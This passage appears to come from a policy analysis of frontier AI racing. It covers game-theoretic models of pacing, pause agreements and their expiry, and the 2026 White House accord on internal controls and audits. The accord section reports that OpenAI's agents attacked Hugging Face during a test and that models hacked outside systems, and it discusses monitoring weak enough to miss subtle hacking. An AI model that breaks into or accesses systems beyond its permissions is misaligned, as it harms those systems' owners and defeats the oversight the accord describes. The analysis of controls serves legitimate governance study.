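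1/(0.3 − 0.1) = 5.

If they race together, their profits grow at 0.2 a year but they also face the risk *h*, so racing is worth

1/(0.3 − 0.2 + *h*) = 1/(0.1 + *h*).

The two are equal when *h* is 0.1, a nearly 10 per cent chance of disaster each year. Above that, both companies earn more by pacing together.

| Risk rate per year | Value of joint pacing | Value of joint racing | What is stable |
|---|---|---|---|
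| 0.05 | 5 | 6.7 | Racing |
| 0.15 | 5 | 4 | Racing or pacing |
| 0.25 | 5 | 2.9 | Pacing |

A pattern is stable, or an equilibrium, if neither company can gain by changing its own behaviour alone. When both can see each other's progress, pacing is stable whenever it is worth at least as much as racing, but racing also remains stable until the risk reaches 0.2. Between 0.1 and 0.2, both companies could therefore end up racing even though they would prefer to pace.

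The limits of this middle region are (1 − *g*)(α − β) and (1 − *g*)α. They differ because a company loses more by slowing down alone than by slowing down together with its rival. For each unit of progress that both companies give up, each loses the 0.4 its own progress would have added but avoids losing the 0.2 its rival's progress would have taken away. A leader that slows down while its rival races loses the full 0.4, so the danger must be greater for slowing down to be worthwhile.

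In that middle region, which resembles the assurance game, public support from Altman and Musk could help even without penalties if it convinced each company that the others would slow down. At a risk of 0.05, their support would change nothing, because either company can get at least 6.7 by racing, whatever the other does, which is more than the 5 it gets from pacing.

Their choice to race could still be terrible for everyone else. At a risk of 0.05 a year, the chance of a disaster within ten years is about 39 per cent. They make it anyway because they count only their lost profits. Fudenberg and Koh note that pacing would be easier to sustain if companies also cared about the harm to society.

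Safety research lets companies that advance in step with safety move faster, so they give up less by holding back. If *g* rose from 0.5 to 0.8 in the example, pacing would become stable at a risk of 0.04 instead of 0.1, and racing would stop being stable at 0.08 instead of 0.2.

Pacing is harder to start when safety has already fallen behind, as Amodei thinks it has. In the example, with a risk of 0.15, two evenly matched companies would both pause for up to about a year to let safety catch up. If they had to wait longer, they would earn more by racing, because during a pause their existing models remain dangerous and their profits stop growing.

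The model assumes that the companies agree on the size of the risk, but real companies may not. If A thinks the risk is 0.15 and B thinks it is 0.05, B will expect to do better by racing, even if A is willing to wait.

### Why hidden progress makes cheating pay

Companies often have more capable models than the ones they sell, so Fudenberg and Koh study a version in which a new capability stays hidden for a fixed period before deployment. The capability earns money, creates danger and becomes visible to the rival only once the company deploys it.

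Suppose the companies have agreed to advance at half speed, and one secretly goes at full speed for two years. When its rival finds out, the cheat is already ahead by a year of full-speed progress. The rival responds by racing, but it can't go faster than full speed, so it never closes the gap. The cheat keeps earning extra profits until a disaster ends them. The longer the cheating goes undetected, the larger the lead, and eventually the lead is worth more than keeping to the agreed pace.

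With the same invented numbers, the longest delay that pacing can survive depends heavily on the risk.

| Risk rate per year | Longest delay at which pacing holds |
|---|---|
| 0.10 | None |
| 0.105 | 3 months |
| 0.12 | 13 months |
| 0.15 | 3.1 years |
| 0.18 | 7.1 years |
| 0.20 or more | Any |

Delays of a few months matter most when companies only slightly prefer pacing to racing. This adds to the earlier formula for detection, which treated the payoffs from cheating as fixed. Here the danger can discourage a company from cheating, and if the risk is high enough, it does so however long the progress stays hidden. Different assumptions about profits would change the particular delays.

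Fudenberg and Koh suggest that an embedded evaluator such as METR could shorten the delay by tracking a company's internal progress. For this to work, the evaluator would have to tell rivals how capable the company's unreleased models were. The arrangements at Anthropic and OpenAI concentrate on misbehaviour, incidents and safeguards, so evaluators there may find dangerous models without showing rivals whether anyone has sped up. OpenAI later published data on how its models' perplexity, a measure of how well they predict text, changed over time. Publishing such figures regularly for unreleased models would come closer to what pacing requires.

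### More laboratories and open publication

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026), a working paper from November, models a race between three laboratories. The race begins when AI can automate machine learning engineering and ends when AI surpasses human scientists in every field. Each laboratory chooses what share of its computing power to use for making its models more capable. A catastrophe at any laboratory destroys the future profits of all three, but a laboratory that reaches the end of the race early has a better chance of winning the commercial prize.

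In Gan's main scenario, the racing laboratories finish in 18 months with a 75 per cent chance of catastrophe. A common rule chosen to maximise their joint profits extends this to 69 months and cuts the chance to about 4 per cent. The 18 months and the 75 per cent are inputs that Gan took from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group.

Labs race because each bears only part of the danger its speed creates and each wants to beat the others to the prize. Gan finds that removing the contest for the prize first closes more than 90 per cent of the gap in catastrophe risk between racing and coordination. Removing it second closes less, and the average over the two orders is 65 per cent. These figures assume that racing carries a 75 per cent chance of catastrophe. If the chance is 25 per cent, the average falls to 44 per cent.

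These percentages depend partly on how Gan set up the model. He assumed that racing laboratories put half their computing power into capability research, then made the contest strong enough to explain that choice, so the contest was bound to matter. The basic point is still plausible, because laboratories that cared only about the shared danger would have much less reason to hurry.

A common rule would also have to be much stricter than the word "pacing" suggests. Cutting research's share of computing power from 50 to 25 per cent delays the finish by only about four months, from 18 to 22.1, because total computing power keeps growing. Under Gan's formula, delaying the finish to 69 months would require the laboratories to cut that share to less than a tenth of 1 per cent, which is close to a pause.

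Laboratories race harder when there are more of them, provided that the industry's total danger at a given research share stays the same. If each new laboratory adds to that danger, the others may devote less to research, but the total risk still rises in the cases Gan calculated. Either way, an agreement among two or three companies may not last if others reach the frontier.

If one laboratory adopts the slower pace alone, its rivals slow down only part of the way. Risk across the industry falls, but much less than it would if the rule applied to everyone. This partly supports Anthropic's argument for withdrawing its own pause commitment.

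In Gan's model, labs would slow to the coordinated pace without any rule if they all immediately published everything they learned about making models more capable. No lab could get ahead, so the contest would disappear. Each lab's research would also advance all the others, so each lab would bear the full danger created by its own work.

In practice, laboratories publish late and keep some research private, and foreign rivals can read whatever they publish. Amodei wants stronger protection against the theft and copying of American models, which conflicts with sharing research. If evaluators reported only how advanced a company's models are, foreign competitors would learn less, but the leader would keep its advantage and the reward for racing would remain.

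### The time left to answer a secret advance

*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026), a second working paper from November 2026, argues that a pause becomes harder to maintain as it continues. It considers two countries, one six months behind the other, that stop making their models more capable but keep acquiring chips. If the follower then secretly breaks the agreement, it can use all the chips it has accumulated, so it needs less time to catch up with the leader's frozen models.

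The follower would need 12 months to catch up at the start of the pause, but only 5.74 months two years later. The leader therefore has less and less time to discover a breach and respond, so both countries have to spend more on monitoring to deter breaches.

In Gan's example, the agreement stops being worthwhile 18.9 months into the pause, when the time to respond falls below 6.89 months and the monitoring needed becomes too expensive.

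| Conditions | How long the agreement can last |
|---|---|
| Main example | 18.9 months |
| Both countries do matching safety research that the other can verify | 25.5 months |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 months |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | It cannot start |

Gan assumed how much the countries value winning and avoiding disaster, so the exact dates are illustrative. The mechanism is more reliable, as long as the agreement restricts research but lets the supply of chips grow. A limit on new chips would push those dates back, but it would be expensive for companies that have committed hundreds of billions of dollars to computing.

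Rival companies may have even less time than the countries in the example. If the follower starts with as much computing power as the leader, it can catch up in 4.4 months instead of 12, and deterring it takes about 2.7 times as much monitoring. If the two are equally capable, the agreement can hold only if a cheater would need a lead of at least 6.89 months to gain a decisive advantage. The leading laboratories are closer to this case than to that of a leader with a distant follower.

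Faster detection therefore has to be in place before a long pause, or early in it. If a lab starts negotiating evaluators' access only after everyone has paused, it may still be negotiating when there is no longer enough time to respond.

### How an agreement to slow down would end

Participants will also want to know when they can speed up again. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) examines this question for a treaty between the NATO countries and China that would cap the computing power used to train a model. Meeting a relaxation condition would raise the cap, while meeting a termination condition would end the agreement.

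Finke judges possible conditions by how accurately they reflect the danger, how easily the parties can verify them, how much freedom they leave each country and whether similar conditions have worked in earlier treaties. A fixed end date is very easy to verify but is a poor measure of whether AI has become safe. Developers who expect the date to hold could also spend the final months preparing to race. Experts could judge directly whether safety research has made enough progress, but governments might disagree with them about what counts as enough. A period without accidents is easy to check but is only weak evidence about more capable models, and someone who wanted to prolong the limits could deliberately cause an accident.

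He recommends that the restrictions apply for five years while a new organisation works out the conditions for relaxing them. If the parties cannot agree on those conditions by then, they can extend the agreement for two more years or end it. This lets them start before they know exactly what would make AI safe. But a country that wants to resume racing could refuse to agree to any conditions or to an extension.

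A country could leave earlier, with four months' notice, if extraordinary events threatened it. Finke based this period on how fast someone outside the agreement could become a serious competitor. He imagines a country that has just obtained enough chips for a training run at the cap and is starting to build a data centre for them. The fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took around four months, so the members would have time to respond before the newcomer caught up. If builders became faster, the notice period would have to be shorter.

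Existing treaties vary widely.

| Agreement | Notice required to leave |
|---|---|
| New START (nuclear weapons, 2010) | 3 months |
| Biological Weapons Convention | 3 months |
| START (nuclear weapons, 1991) | 6 months |
| Paris Agreement (climate) | 1 year, after an initial 3 years |
| Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons | 1 year |
| Washington Naval Treaty | 2 years, after an initial period of about 14 |

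The four months' notice in Finke's proposal falls at the 28th percentile of 86 agreements that Koremenos and Nau studied in 2010, so it would be fairly short but not unusual. This comparison does not show that four months is the right length for AI.

A withdrawal clause also does not guarantee an orderly exit. North Korea announced in 2003 that it was leaving the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, and many members still do not recognise its withdrawal. Finke includes the clause largely because he assumes that a country outside the agreement could realistically reach the frontier, and he would leave it out if none could.

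AI companies could add a notice period to their pledges without waiting for a treaty. If Anthropic's pause commitment had required four months' notice, the company would have had to announce its February 2026 withdrawal in October 2025. Its employees, its rivals and governments would then have had four months to respond while the commitment was still in force.

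## The 2026 White House accord: six signatories, four controls and the first deadlines

Seventeen days after Amodei called for slower progress in frontier AI, he and five other technology executives signed an accord with President Trump. The accord covers how each company controls its models and who checks those controls, but does not limit the pace of AI development.

### What the companies signed

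The White House Accord on Super Intelligence is one page long. "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred term for AI, and on the same day he ordered federal agencies to adopt it. The accord therefore covers today's frontier models, not just some future system smarter than people. Sundar Pichai signed for Google, Amodei for Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Elon Musk for xAI and Jensen Huang for Nvidia. Each company promises four "layers of controls and audits", whose wording The Western Journal quotes:

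1. internal controls that monitor models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, in areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and ensure that models "do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways";
2. an internal team to make sure that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems;
3. an "independent external auditor or evaluator" to assess whether the controls are "operating as intended";
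4. an independent committee of the board of directors to oversee the process and receive the auditors' reports.

The companies will also meet regularly to agree on standards and best practices. The accord leaves open whether the four steps should become law, but the signatories commit to them "regardless of whether this is required of companies", as quoted in IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign 'super intelligence' accord*.

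The first layer applies during training, whereas the 2023 commitments focused on testing models before release. This change is useful because OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during an internal test.

The weakest words may be "operating as intended", because the company decides what its controls are meant to do. If it designed its monitoring to catch only the most obvious hacking attempts, and it does, an auditor could truthfully report that the monitoring works as intended. Auditors in the chemical industry's Responsible Care programme also checked companies' procedures, with no measurable effect on emissions.

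### What the accord leaves out

The accord has no penalties or means of enforcement, and does not specify who chooses the auditors or what standards they apply, as NDTV Profit pointed out. Business Standard's *US AI accord* adds that it does not establish a common government-appointed auditor or a single testing method. Trump called the accord "morally binding". A company that openly hired no auditor would probably face only criticism, though it might face a deception case if it falsely claimed to have hired one.

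Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, argues that without a definition of independence, two developers could fulfil the same promise with assessments of very different rigour. One might hire a firm that had helped to design the controls under review, or limit the audit to areas where it expected to do well. She wants auditors to disclose their business relationships before starting, use defined criteria and have someone independent review their work. Desai runs a firm that sells such audits, so stricter rules could bring it business. Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026), also written by an auditor who could gain business from stricter rules, argues that a credible market would stop careless auditors from undercutting careful ones. Their objection is still sound, because Anthropic's first embedded evaluator, Accenture, is also its business partner, and the accord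 does not settle whether that matters.

None of the four controls requires a company to publish its auditor's findings. The reports go to a committee of the company's own board, so the public may learn that an audit took place but not what it found.

The accord also sets no danger threshold at which a company must stop training or releasing models. A company has to fix the problems it identifies, but it can continue both in the meantime. On the day of the signing, Trump promised to "never stifle the growth" of the technology, according to Associated Press' *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026).

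### The dates announced in December

The accord had no deadlines. On 3 December 2026, just over nine weeks after the signing, members of the administration's AI task force met the six companies, and the White House announced the first deadlines. SpaceX attended for xAI, which is now part of SpaceX.

By 31 December, each company is to form an internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a process for implementing its internal controls. By 31 January 2027, it is to have "minimum internal standards" for those controls. The companies "will aim" to have an independent board committee meet by that date to review compliance, CNA reported.

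Companies will hire their auditors a month before the standards have to exist, so at first the auditors may have nothing definite to audit against. This could be an advantage if a company asks its auditor to comment on the standards, but the auditor would then be assessing rules it had helped to write, which is one of the conflicts Desai describes. There is also no date for completing the first audit, so a company could meet the hiring deadline by signing a contract on 31 December, before anyone has examined a model.

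The phrase "minimum internal standards" is ambiguous too. It might mean one minimum for all six companies, agreed at their regular meetings, or six separate minimums. A shared minimum would let outsiders compare the companies, but the company least worried about AI risk would have to accept it. Associated Press reported that Huang and Zuckerberg had played down concerns about runaway AI, while Amodei and Musk had called for safety measures to catch up.

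### A checklist for the first two deadlines

Each layer can be turned into one question that an outsider could answer from public evidence, except the first, which needs two because it has two deadlines.

| Question | Due | Evidence for "yes" | Evidence for "partly" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Has the company announced a process for its internal controls? | 31 December | A dated document covering cyber, biological and chemical threats and unauthorised access | A document that omits some of these, or a link to an old safety framework |
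| Does it have minimum standards for those controls? | 31 January | The text of the standards and a list of the models they cover | A statement that standards exist |
| Does an internal team check the controls? | 31 December | The team's head, powers and place in the company | A team that checks controls it also runs |
| Has it hired an independent auditor? | 31 December | The auditor's name, its task and its other business with the company | An auditor that covers only some controls or has close business ties |
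| Has an independent board committee met? | 31 January, as an aim | The members' names and the date of the meeting | A committee that has not yet met |

A company that delivers late also gets "partly". "No" means the company has published nothing by the deadline, though it may have acted without publishing. The 2023 scores had the same limitation.

All six signatories had published safety frameworks by the end of 2025, so any of them could present its old framework as the new process. An old framework should count as meeting the commitment only if it covers models gaining unauthorised access to other systems, which the accord adds to the usual list of problems.

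In early December 2026, before any deadline had arrived, the public record was thin.

| Company | Auditor | Process, standards, team and committee |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Partly: has named Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire | Not yet due |
| Anthropic | Partly: has named Accenture, METR and SecureBio | Not yet due |
| Google | Not yet due | Not yet due |
| Meta | Not yet due | Not yet due |
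| Nvidia | Not yet due | Not yet due |
| xAI | Not yet due | Not yet due |

OpenAI's projects with Apollo and METR fit the third layer because they examine OpenAI's safeguards and monitoring. But none of the four projects described in ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* deals with biological or chemical threats, so OpenAI has covered only some of the controls to date.

Anthropic chose its evaluators under the plan Amodei announced before the accord. METR's access is broad enough that this entry could become a "yes" if Anthropic confirms that METR's work covers all the first-layer controls. METR would then be checking two of the six signatories. Few organisations can do this work, and if several companies depend on the same one, a mistake in its methods could affect all of them.

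Even five "yes" answers would show only that a company had set up the promised arrangements. A count of serious incidents would better test whether those arrangements work. California alleged in its November lawsuit that the Hugging Face attack was one of 80 incidents showing a "loss of control" at OpenAI, according to ITPro. If every signatory published such a count each year, using the same definition, outsiders could see whether each company's models were breaking into fewer systems than before.

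### How the accord differs from the 2023 commitments

| | 2023 commitments | 2026 accord |
|---|---|---|
| Signatories | Seven, later sixteen | Six |
| Content | Eight commitments, from red-teaming to watermarking | Four layers of control, plus regular meetings |
| Deadlines | None | First ones on 31 December 2026 and 31 January 2027 |
| Role of outside experts | Help test models before release | Assess whether the company's controls work |
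| Who oversees delivery | Nobody named | A committee of each company's board |
| Public reports | On every significant new model | Not required by any of the four layers |

All six companies except xAI had signed the 2023 commitments. The accord is better designed because it has dates and gives someone at each company the job of checking, but it is worse on publication. Wang and colleagues could score sixteen companies without inside access because the companies had published so much. A researcher who tried the same with the accord might find little more than six announcements.

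Some of the promises may require very little. The Boston Globe's *Seven AI companies agree to safeguards after pressure from the White House* (2023) reported that experts thought the companies' practices already reflected their 2023 commitments. The law firm Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) makes a similar point about the accord, noting that many developers already have internal safety teams. The external auditor seems to be a deeper commitment, because a company has to let outsiders examine its controls. But states are also moving towards audits. The firm points to a requirement for safety audits in Illinois and to new California laws that set up a process for validating AI auditors. If the signatories hire auditors, it will be hard to tell how much the accord influenced that decision.

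### The companies that did not sign

Satya Nadella of Microsoft and Jeff Bezos, the founder of Amazon, attended the White House meeting but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord*. The heads of the chipmaker AMD and the software company Palantir did not sign either. Microsoft and Amazon were among the first seven signatories in 2023, so on this measure the new coalition is narrower. No Chinese developer signed.

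For now, these absences give the signatories little reason to leave. A team, an auditor and a board committee cost very little compared with a frontier developer's spending on computing power, and none of them delays a model. Microsoft therefore gains almost no time by staying out. A signatory that left would also save less than it might seem, because it would still have to comply with state laws and the EU's AI Act.

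That would change if the accord became more demanding. Suppose the six companies agreed at one of their regular meetings to require an outside audit before each model's release, and each audit took two months. Microsoft, Amazon and Chinese developers could use that time to win customers. IANS reported Trump as saying of the competition with China that "you're probably not going to have a second place". A signatory that agreed with him would find even a short delay hard to accept, because in models of racing a larger prize makes restraint harder to sustain. The present membership can probably support the accord as written, but not a much stricter one.

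Business customers could make membership more valuable by preferring suppliers with a credible audit. Outsiders would then lose sales, and Microsoft and Amazon might want to join. Desai argues that buyers need to know who performed an assessment and what it excluded. Without published reports, they cannot tell a careful signatory from a careless one, or be sure that either is safer than a company outside the accord.

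The accord also refers to companies "training and deploying" frontier models. Crowell & Moring points out that far more companies deploy models than train them, and that it is unclear whether the deployers will adopt the same controls. A bank that builds an agent on a signatory's model could give the agent access to systems the signatory's auditor never examined.

Antitrust law is a more immediate reason to leave. Crowell & Moring warn that regular meetings between competitors to set standards may raise antitrust concerns, and report that plaintiffs have already sued over the companies' alleged coordination to "pace" AI development. The large American banks faced a similar problem in the Net-Zero Banking Alliance. An AI company that feared such a lawsuit could leave the accord and keep its auditor, team and committee, since only the meetings require its rivals. The administration's support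 may make federal action less likely, but private plaintiffs and state attorneys general could still sue.

The signatories seem more likely to keep their commitments only in part than to leave the accord. Leaving would attract attention and offend the president, while a company that stays can choose a friendly auditor and publish nothing.

### Supporters, critics and the government's role

Zuckerberg called the accord "a significant positive step" that should give people more confidence in each laboratory's technology. David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, wrote that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety. Huang said that trust and innovation "are not in conflict". Amodei was more cautious, calling the accord only "a start". *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reported the comments by Sacks, Huang and Amodei.

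The best argument in its favour is that a safety warning could reach people with authority over the chief executive, because under the fourth layer the teams that run the controls report to a board committee of independent directors. On the day of the signing, as Basu also noted, the New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had brushed aside internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. The committee would help only if its directors understood the warning and were willing to act on it.

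Critics object that the government has left the companies to police themselves after a series of serious failures. Mark Warner, the Senate Intelligence Committee's vice chairman, accused Trump of failing to take AI's dangers seriously, according to NDTV Profit. Others object to the administration's secrecy about a separate voluntary scheme, which Trump ordered in June 2026, for the government to examine frontier models before release. ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) asked the administration to publish its framework for those reviews, arguing that Congress needed it to write its own rules.

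The government could still provide an independent check, most obviously through the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, a division of the Commerce Department. But PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported in November that the center's staff had been asked to report informally to a White House office, which raised concerns about its independence. Officials who helped negotiate the accord might be reluctant to announce that it was failing.

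Trump has also created a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate federal policy. One of its four leaders is Andrew Ferguson, the chairman of the FTC, which can act against companies that make misleading claims. The group must report on AI's risks and opportunities within 120 days of 4 October 2026, or by about 1 February 2027, the day after the companies' second deadline. Congress is considering the FRONTIER Act, which Crowell & Moring say contains many of the accord's principles, including independent evaluation. If it passes, companies with serious auditors will have less to change than those with lenient ones.
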